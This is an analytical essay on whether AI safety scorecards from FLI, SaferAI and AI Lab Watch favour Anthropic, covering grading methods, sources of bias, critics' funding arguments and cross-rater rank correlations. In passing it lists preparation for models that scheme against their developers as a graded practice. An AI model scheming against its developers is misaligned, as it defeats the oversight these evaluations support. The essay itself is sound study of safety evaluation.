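# Do AI safety scorecards favor developers close to the safety community?

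## The scorecards and three ways a grade could be skewed

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades AI developers on their safety practices, such as how they test models for dangerous abilities, what they promise to do if a test finds them, and how they treat employees who raise safety concerns. Nonprofits and independent researchers publish the best-known scorecards, newspapers report the results, and the graders hope that companies will compete for better marks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, usually comes first. Critics attribute this partly to friendships, shared funders and shared beliefs between the graders and the company. That accusation can mean several things, and it is hard to judge any of them without knowing how the graders decide on a grade.

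### Three scorecards

The dispute is mostly about three scorecards. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. FLI published its first index in November 2024 and its fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, in July 2026. The fourth edition grades nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) on nearly everything that could count as safety, from benchmark results to whistleblowing rules and lobbying.

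SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a review against 65 criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%. The approach comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, is a technical expert at the international and European standards bodies, according to the OECD's *Siméon Campos*. SaferAI presented its first ratings, then out of five, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, where it criticized the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for not explicitly referring to the mature literature on managing risk.

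Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) called the project unfunded and unaffiliated with anyone. He scored seven companies on what they do about extreme risks, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights against theft, and preparing for models that scheme against their developers. He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses the words more than the numbers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, but it still matters because FLI uses part of it.

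### The safety community, and why people place Anthropic in it

The safety community is the network of researchers, nonprofits and donors who work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Its members came to see AI as one of the gravest dangers. The network has no membership list, but people in it read the same forums, apply to some of the same donors and move between a fairly small set of employers. It has also become a political force. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes AI safety political action committees as a major source of money in the US midterm campaigns.

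The graders have clear connections to this network. Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch on the Effective Altruism Forum, and SaferAI presented its first ratings on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the community's discussion. Campos earlier co-founded EffiSciences, which trained hundreds of French students in AI safety, according to the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*. When SaferAI sought donations through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Campos drew no salary and lived on other grants.

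Anthropic came out of the same community. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, saying they aimed to build advanced AI while treating it as possibly catastrophic. It published the first safety framework, in September 2023. Some of its early investors and board members came from effective altruism, and it has hired from the community's nonprofits. The community is small enough that people get confused about who works where. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* had mistaken him for another commenter and wrongly thought he worked at Anthropic.

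None of this yet amounts to closeness that one could test, which would require documented links between a particular rater and a particular developer through money, jobs, family, advisory roles or stated beliefs. Shared beliefs are the loosest of these links. FLI and Anthropic, for example, agree that the danger from AI is real but disagree about much of what follows from that. FLI's indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while Anthropic competes to build the most capable models in the world.

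### How FLI makes a grade

FLI's staff first choose the indicators, which are the individual items a scorecard covers, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. A domain is a group of indicators that receives its own grade. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. FLI carried 35 over from the previous edition and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use.

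| Domain | Indicators | One of them | Share of the overall score per indicator, if reviewers weigh them equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on a public safety benchmark | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds for risk | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling future systems | 4.2% |
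| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts | 1.7% |

The last column is based on each domain counting for a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has. Reviewers don't have to weigh indicators equally, so the real shares could be quite different.

Next, the staff collect evidence. For this edition they gathered material up to June 3, 2026: technical documents that companies publish alongside their models, research papers, policies, interviews, press reports, and answers to a 35-question survey that FLI emailed to the companies in April. They arrange it in grading sheets by company and indicator. The entries can differ greatly in detail. On tests for biological and chemical risks, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 covers the company's decision about the level of risk,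 its reasons, five kinds of test and how the testers set them up, while the entry for DeepSeek's V4 is "Not Mentioned". The sheets also summarize Chinese regulation, so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies only by the Western habit of publishing voluntary commitments.

Some of this material comes from the other two scorecards. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but its own reviewers do the scoring. For Existential Safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of each company's safety research and adds later papers and missing companies.

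Seven reviewers then grade the companies. Six hold university posts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Each reviewer grades only the domains that suit their field and gives every company a letter grade in each. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so under the instructions one reviewer may focus mostly on outside testing and another on bug bounties. The sheets do contain grading scales that describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could fail.

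Each letter grade corresponds to a number on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. For example, if three reviewers gave an invented company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) in one domain, its score for that domain would be 2.43.

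FLI keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers can see the evidence given to reviewers, the average grades and some unattributed comments, but not who gave which grade or how far the reviewers disagreed. FLI lists as a limitation that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". Confidentiality probably makes reviewers more candid about powerful companies, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a reviewer with ties to a company graded it more kindly than the others did.

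### How SaferAI makes a score

SaferAI, by contrast, uses 65 criteria with fixed weights. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each criterion, a researcher compares the company's framework with a checklist and picks one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Firm promises earn more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

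SaferAI's method is distinctive because it prints the reasoning behind its scores. For example, Amazon's 25% for coverage of known risks appears next to the passage in which Amazon names its three risk areas and a note that persuasion and loss of control are missing. Amazon scored 0% on explaining why it had left such risks out, because the researchers found nothing to quote. Readers who think the 25% should have been 50% can calculate the effect on Amazon's overall score. The coverage criterion is half of a subgroup that makes up 40% of its group, and the group is a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore carries 5% of the total, so Amazon would gain 1.25 percentage points.

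SaferAI's scores still involve judgment. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins, and it set the weights by its own view of what matters. The criteria come from a risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues. But a reader who suspects a score is unfair can look up the sentence it is based on, which nobody outside FLI can do for a reviewer's grade.

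### Three ways a score could be skewed

Take two invented developers, Alder and Birch. Alder's founders come from the safety community and Birch's do not.

*Favoritism in grading* means giving a close developer a higher grade than another developer would get for the same evidence under the same criterion. Suppose Alder and Birch publish the same sentence, which says they will delay a release if tests show serious danger, "where management considers this appropriate". A reviewer who has known Alder's safety staff for years reads it as a promise in Alder's policy and gives a B, but reads it as an escape clause in Birch's policy and gives a C. The reviewer could do this without being dishonest or even noticing the difference.

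*Skewed criteria* means choosing or weighting criteria so that developers who share the rater's beliefs score higher, even if every grade is fair. For example, a scorecard might have ten items, with four about plans for keeping control of superhuman systems and none about fraud or child abuse. Alder has published such plans. Birch spends as much on safety, but on teams that find and remove abusive material. Alder would score higher even though every grade is correct.

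*Unequal evidence* means that raters learn more about some developers than about others. Suppose Alder and Birch run identical anonymous hotlines for worried employees. Alder describes its hotline in the rater's survey, perhaps because someone there knows the people who sent it, while Birch's lawyers leave the survey unanswered. The grading sheet then has a full paragraph for Alder and "nothing found" for Birch. Even a fair and careful reviewer with sensible criteria will give Alder the better grade.

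Such differences are not always clearly faults. All criteria reflect somebody's beliefs, and a rater who fears catastrophe will naturally ask about it. The complaint that criteria are skewed is stronger when the result carries a broad label like "AI safety", or when a company earns points for voicing a belief rather than acting on it. A company that hides its safety practices arguably deserves a low mark for openness, but its practices are not necessarily bad, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

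### Why the ranking cannot settle it

A ranking with Alder on top fits any of these stories. It also fits the simplest one, that Alder does more for safety. The Stanford textbook chapter *Validity* makes the general point about AI benchmarks: people who use a score to rank one lab above another treat it as a statement about a hidden property, well beyond the items it covers. Write a company's score as

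S = P + F + C + E

where P is the score it would earn for its actual practices under some reference set of criteria, with full evidence and even-handed grading. F is what favoritism adds, C is the effect of using the rater's criteria in place of the reference set, and E is the effect of gaps in the evidence. Readers see only S. There is also no neutral value for C, since somebody has to pick the reference set.

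Closeness makes the problem worse because it may well affect P. We should expect founders who sincerely worry about catastrophic risk to do more about it than people who think the worry is silly, so a close company could top the table even if the scorecards had no bias. Agreement among several scorecards isn't independent evidence either. Where FLI's reviewers work from indicators and evidence that SaferAI assembled, a slant in that material can affect both results.

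Telling these possibilities apart takes different kinds of evidence. Blind re-scoring, in which people grade the same evidence without knowing which company it describes, would reveal favoritism. If Alder's advantage shrinks when its name is hidden, some of that advantage came from graders knowing the name. If three reviewers grade each domain and one of them gives Alder a full letter too much in all six, Alder's overall score rises by a third of a point, slightly less than the 0.38 by which Anthropic led OpenAI in FLI's Summer 2026 edition. One biased reviewer on a panel like that could not have produced the whole lead, though a bias shared by most of the panel could have. The usual remedies in refereeing are to have reviewers with ties step aside, have graders work blind, or have the rater publish individual grades.

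The test for skewed criteria is to change the list or the weights and see whether the ranking changes. Blind re-scoring would miss this kind of skew because the blind graders would apply the same criteria. Anyone can try new weights on SaferAI's published scores in a spreadsheet. With FLI's scores, an outsider can reweight only the six domains, because reviewers never score the individual indicators. If the ranking depends on the weights, replacing the reviewers would not fix the problem. The rater has to defend its choice of criteria, broaden it, or give the scorecard a narrower name.

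When graders have less evidence about some companies than others, they should either get more facts about those companies from auditors, regulators or former employees, or grade every company a second time using only the kinds of evidence available for all of them. SaferAI has tried something like the second approach. It first rated companies on all their public documents, then only on their frameworks, partly because companies that publish a lot would otherwise have an advantage. As a result, a company can now score well on a policy it doesn't follow. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the report that should have contained them, but SaferAI's current ratings don't cover that lapse.

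## Who says the scorecards are biased, and how the raters answer

Axios made a mild version of the accusation in July 2026 in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a news report on FLI's fourth index. It noted that FLI has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share significant concerns about advanced AI.

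Axios did not say that these concerns help Anthropic, and it isn't obvious that they would, because harsher grading alone cannot put Anthropic first. Suppose worry led the reviewers to take another full grade point off every company. Anthropic would drop from 2.66 to 1.66 and OpenAI from 2.28 to 1.28, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Mistral, at 0.33, could only fall to zero, so Anthropic's lead over it would shrink from 2.33 to 1.66.

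Shared beliefs would help Anthropic only if reviewers rewarded it for agreeing with them, either because agreement is one of the criteria or because they read its documents more kindly. The first possibility has some basis. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and the institute criticizes Mistral's leadership for downplaying them. The point about the panel, taken further than Axios took it, is therefore mostly a claim that the criteria are skewed.

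### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in July, when it first appeared in the index, and told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes open-source efforts. Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter them. Mistral says the businesses that use its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can add whatever safety controls their situation requires. If that is right, a scorecard based on the developer's own safeguards will miss many of the safeguards that matter.

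Mistral also warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and presented open models that outsiders can examine as the check on that power. Mistral is alleging that FLI skewed its criteria by picking a list of dangers that suits closed developers and leaving out one that closed developers create.

How many points a developer loses for releasing its weights depends on the individual indicators, but open weights can't explain all of Mistral's score. A company that releases its weights can still publish a full safety framework and answer a survey, and Mistral did neither. A bias toward closed models also wouldn't favor Anthropic in particular, since it would help OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI just as much. xAI still failed, scoring 0.65, below the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai at 0.88.

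Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, asked FLI about the same pattern, in which closed American companies took the top four places and open-weight developers clustered near the bottom. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, replied that the top three might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have worked on it longest. He declined to speculate about which.

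Other companies have mostly not disputed their grades. When TIME covered the first edition in December 2024, Meta, which had just received an F, did not respond to a request for comment, and neither did xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A year later, for *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, Kachwala (2025) received the reply "Legacy media lies" from xAI, apparently an automated response. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their safety work without disputing their grades, while Meta, Anthropic and three Chinese developers did not reply. Silence doesn't show that a company agrees with its grade, since it may see little to gain from arguing publicly about an F. Still, Mistral is unusual among the low scorers in having given a reason.

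People who work on the present harms of AI could make a related complaint. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* objects to the outsized attention given to superintelligence when existing models already need urgent governance, although the group says it takes long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch makes this objection about AI policy and does not direct it at the scorecards. Applied to FLI's index, it would mean that Existential Safety should count for less than Current Harms.

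The Future of Life Institute concedes part of this. One of its reviewers described the Current Harms domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute lists harms that benchmarks capture poorly, including self-harm, effects on education, environmental costs and the concentration of power. The concern about concentration of power is close to Mistral's complaint.

### The funding argument

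The most specific argument about money concerns SaferAI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, compares AI safety with medicine. The writers say that if an early investor in a drug company funded the institute that evaluates its drug, and one of the company's employees advised the institute on its methods, the institute would have to disclose these ties even if its reports were critical.

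These critics believe SaferAI is in much the same position. They say its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, and that an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board gives input on the ratings method. They also say SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. Each claim can be checked against public records, but even if all of them are true, they only give a reason to suspect bias and don't show that any score was skewed.

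The writers concede that SaferAI's evaluations "appear rigorous", that it publishes its method and that its criticisms are specific. They also say it has downgraded Anthropic three times, though the scores they list (2.2, 1.9 and the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two downgrades. They conclude that the arrangement is the problem, whatever the scores turn out to be. They allege a risk of favoritism in grading but don't claim to have found any.

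That is a fair standard for disclosure, since readers of a drug trial want to know who paid for it even when the trial is sound. But disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic's score is too high. The downgrades don't show that either, because a sympathetic rater could lower a developer's score by less than the evidence called for. Anthropic stayed in first place throughout.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also examines funding across the wider field. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), recommends roughly 30 to 40 percent of all tracked AI safety funding. One of its co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The paper found no evidence that his job has influenced a grant, and no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

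They raise a separate worry about METR, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models with the companies' permission and might lose that permission if its findings were too critical. This worry applies much less to the scorecards, because FLI and SaferAI work mainly from published documents, which a company cannot easily withhold from one unfriendly rater. AI Lab Watch is unfunded, so any bias in it would have to come from beliefs or friendships.

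A much more hostile version comes from outside the safety community. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, writes in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that investors in AI companies also support the institutions that assess them, and that safety groups gain power from the alarm they spread. Its main example of an evaluator is METR. The foundation is concerned with who will control AI and doesn't claim that anyone's grade is too high. The motive it describes would also lead to lower grades, because a rater who gains power from alarm has reason to make every developer look dangerous, including Anthropic.

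### An argument about which raters survive

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarizes an essay that effective altruists discussed online in March 2026. The essay argues that the field could become biased without anyone intending it. In its account, effective altruism steers talented people into AI companies, some of which become enormously valuable and make their employees rich. The employees donate through the philanthropic network they already know, and part of the money reaches groups that evaluate their employer. Groups whose work is compatible with the company's continued operation do well, while those that think it should stop or submit to outside control find money harder to get, although no donor has set out to punish them.

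Scorecards as a group can favor one developer even if every grader is unbiased. Suppose ten honest raters each choose their own criteria, and five rank a developer called Alder first while the other five rank its rival, Birch, first. Alder's wealthy employees donate to the raters whose idea of safety makes sense to them. A few years later, four of the raters that prefer Alder are still publishing, but only one of those that prefer Birch is. The criteria across the field are now skewed toward Alder, and newspaper readers see it win four scorecards out of five, even though no reviewer did anyone a favor and no rater changed its criteria.

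The essay's author says what should happen within five years if the worry is justified:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

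The author would admit to being wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the funding and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Critics rarely commit to numbers like this, though the author presents them as rough hypotheses. But the predictions are about budgets, and all of them could come true even if every scorecard were fair. The author also suspects that FLI would be among the groups that lose out because it wants outside limits on companies like Anthropic, so the argument fits FLI's scorecard, the best known, poorly.

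None of these critics claims that a particular rater gave Anthropic a better grade than its evidence deserved because of a tie to the company. Axios described the reviewers' beliefs, Mistral attacked the criteria, and the writers on funding described conflicts of interest. A reader could infer favoritism from these points together, but none of the critics identifies a grade that is too high and shows why. They barely mention unequal evidence, which FLI lists among its own limitations.

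### Critics who think Anthropic gets too much credit

Some of the loudest criticism of Anthropic in late 2026 came from within the safety community. On November 18, shortly before the company's public offering, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges.

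Tegmark and FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, signed. So did Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the Summer 2026 index. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose benchmarks FLI uses in its Current Harms domain, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's leaders went further in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" of all the companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Aguirre wrote that Anthropic's safety commitments "are not worth the blogs they are posted on".

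The signatories were attacking Anthropic, not its ratings. Some of them also had other reasons to dislike the company: Igor Babuschkin co-founded its competitor xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Still, the episode makes it hard to believe that Anthropic comes first in FLI's index simply because of friendship. FLI picks the indicators and gathers the evidence, and the people who run it do not seem fond of Anthropic. In July, Krueger had already called the AI companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that FLI published with the index.

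The November complaints about Anthropic from FLI's leaders are only limited evidence against bias in its scorecard. FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and the complaints included later events, such as Anthropic's filing for its public offering, so the leaders' opinion may have hardened in between. More importantly, hostility toward a company does not rule out skewed criteria, because people can despise Anthropic for breaking its promises and still run a scorecard that awards points for written promises.

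The November criticism suggests one way FLI's criteria might favor Anthropic, since none of the 37 indicators measures how hard a company is pushing toward recursive self-improvement. Someone who considers that race the main danger could object that the index grades Anthropic on its paperwork and ignores the most dangerous thing it does. Mistral makes the same kind of objection, that the rater left out the danger that matters. Tegmark and Aguirre do not draw this conclusion, and Anthropic's first place in July does not contradict Tegmark calling it "the most guilty" in November. The index covers many practices and gave the best company a C+, while Tegmark was talking about one activity.

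Krishan similarly asked how Anthropic could rank first while facing questions about whether its technology helped target a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in a missile strike that killed around 120 girls. FLI's reviewers had criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to the strike. However, military use is only one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weigh the nine equally, falling from an A to an F on military use lowers a company's overall score by about 0.07, compared with Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI. A reader who considers military use decisive could therefore accept every grade and still reject the ranking.

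### How the raters reply

The main defense from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is that its reviewers have no conflicts of interest, but its account of the method never defines a conflict. The omission is strange because FLI asks companies in its 2026 survey to describe their financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependencies with each outside evaluator they use. The biographies FLI prints for its own reviewers cover their posts, research and awards, but include no declaration of such ties. Completing the same form for its seven reviewers would take little work and would answer much of the suspicion about money.

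It would not settle the suspicion that reviewers' beliefs bias their grades. Krueger's signature on *The MisAnthropic Statement* is not a financial tie, and plenty of people would not call it a conflict. But if he grades the next edition, Anthropic could reasonably ask whether a reviewer who has publicly declared it unsafe will read its documents with an open mind. Mistral could ask something similar about reviewers who think its leaders are wrong about the risk. FLI probably can't find experts without opinions on AI risk, so its best option may be to recruit reviewers who disagree with each other.

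FLI also points to its absolute grading standards, which are meant to hold companies to the same expectations regardless of size or country. Anthropic can lead the table with a C+ because the grades are absolute. But absolute standards offer little protection against favoritism, since a reviewer can still read the same vague sentence differently for different companies.

FLI defends its choice of criteria by saying that its domains reflect rules and commitments made elsewhere, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the G7's reporting process. For the Summer 2026 edition, it showed reviewers the relevant parts of state laws in California, New York and Illinois as background, not as a marking scheme. This defence is good but limited. If legislators ask for the same things as FLI, the criteria are not just the private concerns of the safety community.

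Existential Safety is the exception. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover a company's strategy for existential risk. It included the subject because prominent researchers consider such planning urgent, and it cites a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Bengio was on the panel for the first edition, according to TIME. FLI's justification for a sixth of the total score therefore comes from people who share the beliefs that critics are asking about. The domain adds little to Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival, OpenAI, since both received a D+ in it.

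On unequal evidence, FLI says it used the same search protocols and standards of evidence for every company, and it invites corrections by email. But FLI cannot find information that a company has never published, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Tegmark told Axios that more than half of the companies now take part, compared with little or no interest at the start, and said this "shows that they care". Participation might also depend on whether a company finds it worthwhile to talk to FLI.

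The raters' best reply to the funding argument is the evidence they publish. Anyone who thinks Tallinn's money earned Anthropic extra points at SaferAI can check each of the company's scores against the passage printed beside it, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* does not identify any of them as too high.

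## What the published scores show across raters

Anthropic comes first in all the overall scores below, as the accusation of favoritism implies, though its lead ranges from clear to almost nothing. The accusation also implies that xAI, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese developers rank at the bottom, but the bottom is much less stable. Four different companies have come last in FLI's four editions, and Chinese developers have several times beaten American ones.

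### FLI's four editions

FLI's first edition, in December 2024, covered 42 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C and Meta last with an F, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The first column below shows that edition's letter grades, and the other columns show scores out of 4.3. The later editions had 33, 35 and 37 indicators, so the first is a poor baseline for measuring change. Z.ai was called Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

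| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

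Anthropic led OpenAI overall by 0.54 in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, 0.36 in Winter 2025 and 0.38 in Summer 2026. OpenAI scored higher on Current Harms in Summer 2025, with a B to Anthropic's B-. In Winter 2025 Anthropic had the best score in all six domains, although OpenAI got the same letter grade in three of them. OpenAI took the lead in Risk Assessment in Summer 2026.

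The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, OpenAI's overall score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but that was enough to cross the boundary between a C+ and a C. The institute also graded the same 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

In the two latest editions, the biggest gap is between Google DeepMind in third place and the developer in fourth. In Winter 2025 that gap was 0.91, while Google DeepMind trailed Anthropic by 0.59. In Summer 2026 the two figures were closer, at 0.69 and 0.65. Favoritism toward Anthropic alone would not explain the gap below third place. A critic would also have to explain why the graders favored OpenAI and Google DeepMind over Meta and xAI.

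Over the four editions, last place went to Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, in that order. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each finished last in the first edition that included them, so the last-place company has changed partly because FLI keeps adding companies that score badly. Among the six companies in all four editions, the lowest were Meta, Zhipu AI, Meta again and xAI.

The Chinese developers don't all rank at the bottom either. Zhipu AI ranked above xAI and Meta in the first edition. Renamed Z.ai, it ranked just above Meta in Winter 2025, and in Summer 2026 it and Alibaba Cloud both ranked above xAI. DeepSeek has done worse, though in Winter 2025 it scored only 0.15 below xAI, which came fourth.

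Small differences in the lower half mean very little. If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a third of a letter, say from a C to a C+, the company's overall score rises by 0.3 ÷ 18, or about 0.017. Two such changes would have lifted Meta above Z.ai in Winter 2025. Closing Anthropic's 0.38 lead in Summer 2026 would take about 23. A critic could reasonably dismiss the order of the weakest companies as noise, but not Anthropic's first place.

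### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI's scores in the next table come from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the column shows how the companies' promises compared in 2025. The other column shows the scores on AI Lab Watch (2025) on July 13, 2025, two months before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site. A dash means the rater did not score the company.

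| Developer | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% |
| G42 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 21% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% |
| Amazon | 18% | – |
| xAI | 16% | 3% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – |
| Magic | 11% | – |
| Naver | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | 1% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point in SaferAI's ratings, less than a company can gain by moving up one step on coverage of known risks. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic in two of SaferAI's four groups, with 32% against 26% for identifying risks and 28% against 21% for analyzing them. Anthropic was slightly ahead on treating risks, 41% to 38%, and far ahead on governance, 49% to 35%. It would be fair to read SaferAI's table as showing the two companies roughly level, which would be much weaker grounds for an accusation of favoritism.

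Anthropic leads by six points at AI Lab Watch, where Google DeepMind is second instead of OpenAI. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic in three of the seven categories: preparing for models that scheme against their developers (8% to 3%), preparing for extreme security (5% to 3%), and planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon (26% to 14%). Anthropic made up the difference mainly by testing its models for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks.

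Low scores from these two raters don't fit the accusation very well. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, did fit it. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that xAI came last of six companies with 0 out of 5, and that Meta and Mistral were also in the "very weak" category. In the 2025 paper, though, the bottom three were Cohere, a Canadian company, Naver, a South Korean one, and Magic, an American coding startup. xAI was level with the chipmaker NVIDIA. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third. At AI Lab Watch, Microsoft scored the same 3% as xAI.

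SaferAI's table doesn't include Mistral or the Chinese developers, so it provides no evidence that they belong near the bottom. Stelling and colleagues covered only companies that had published a safety framework. Mistral and Zhipu AI had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the promise. Giving all four a zero would have made SaferAI's ranking look more like FLI's without adding information.

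The order also varies among raters. On openness, for example, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts Anthropic in the same middle group as OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with Mistral and xAI in the bottom group.

### How closely the rankings agree

FLI and SaferAI both rated five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Spearman's rank correlation gives a number for how well two such rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated rankings average about 0. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. Then

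ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies. For five companies, n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120.

| Developer | Rank at SaferAI | Rank at FLI, Winter 2025 | Squared difference | Rank at FLI, Summer 2026 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
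| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | 2 |

SaferAI's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 (1 − 36/120) with FLI's Winter 2025 ranking and 0.9 (1 − 12/120) with its Summer 2026 ranking. AI Lab Watch rated the same five companies, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's, 0.8 with FLI's from Winter 2025 and 0.9 with FLI's from Summer 2026.

Five companies are too few for these high correlations to prove much. There are 120 ways to order five companies, and 14 of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.7 with SaferAI's. A random order would therefore match SaferAI's at least as well as FLI's Winter 2025 order did about 12% of the time. For the Summer 2026 figure, the chance is 5 in 120, or about 4%.

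These correlations also depend heavily on small differences in SaferAI's scores. If Google DeepMind had scored two percentage points higher, it would have overtaken Meta, and the correlations would have been 0.9 and 1 instead of 0.7 and 0.9.

Part of the agreement also comes from Anthropic's first place, which critics dispute. Without Anthropic, the correlation for the other four companies is 0.4 with FLI's Winter 2025 order and 0.8 with the Summer 2026 order. The raters agree that Anthropic is first and xAI is low, but they agree less on the order of the companies in between.

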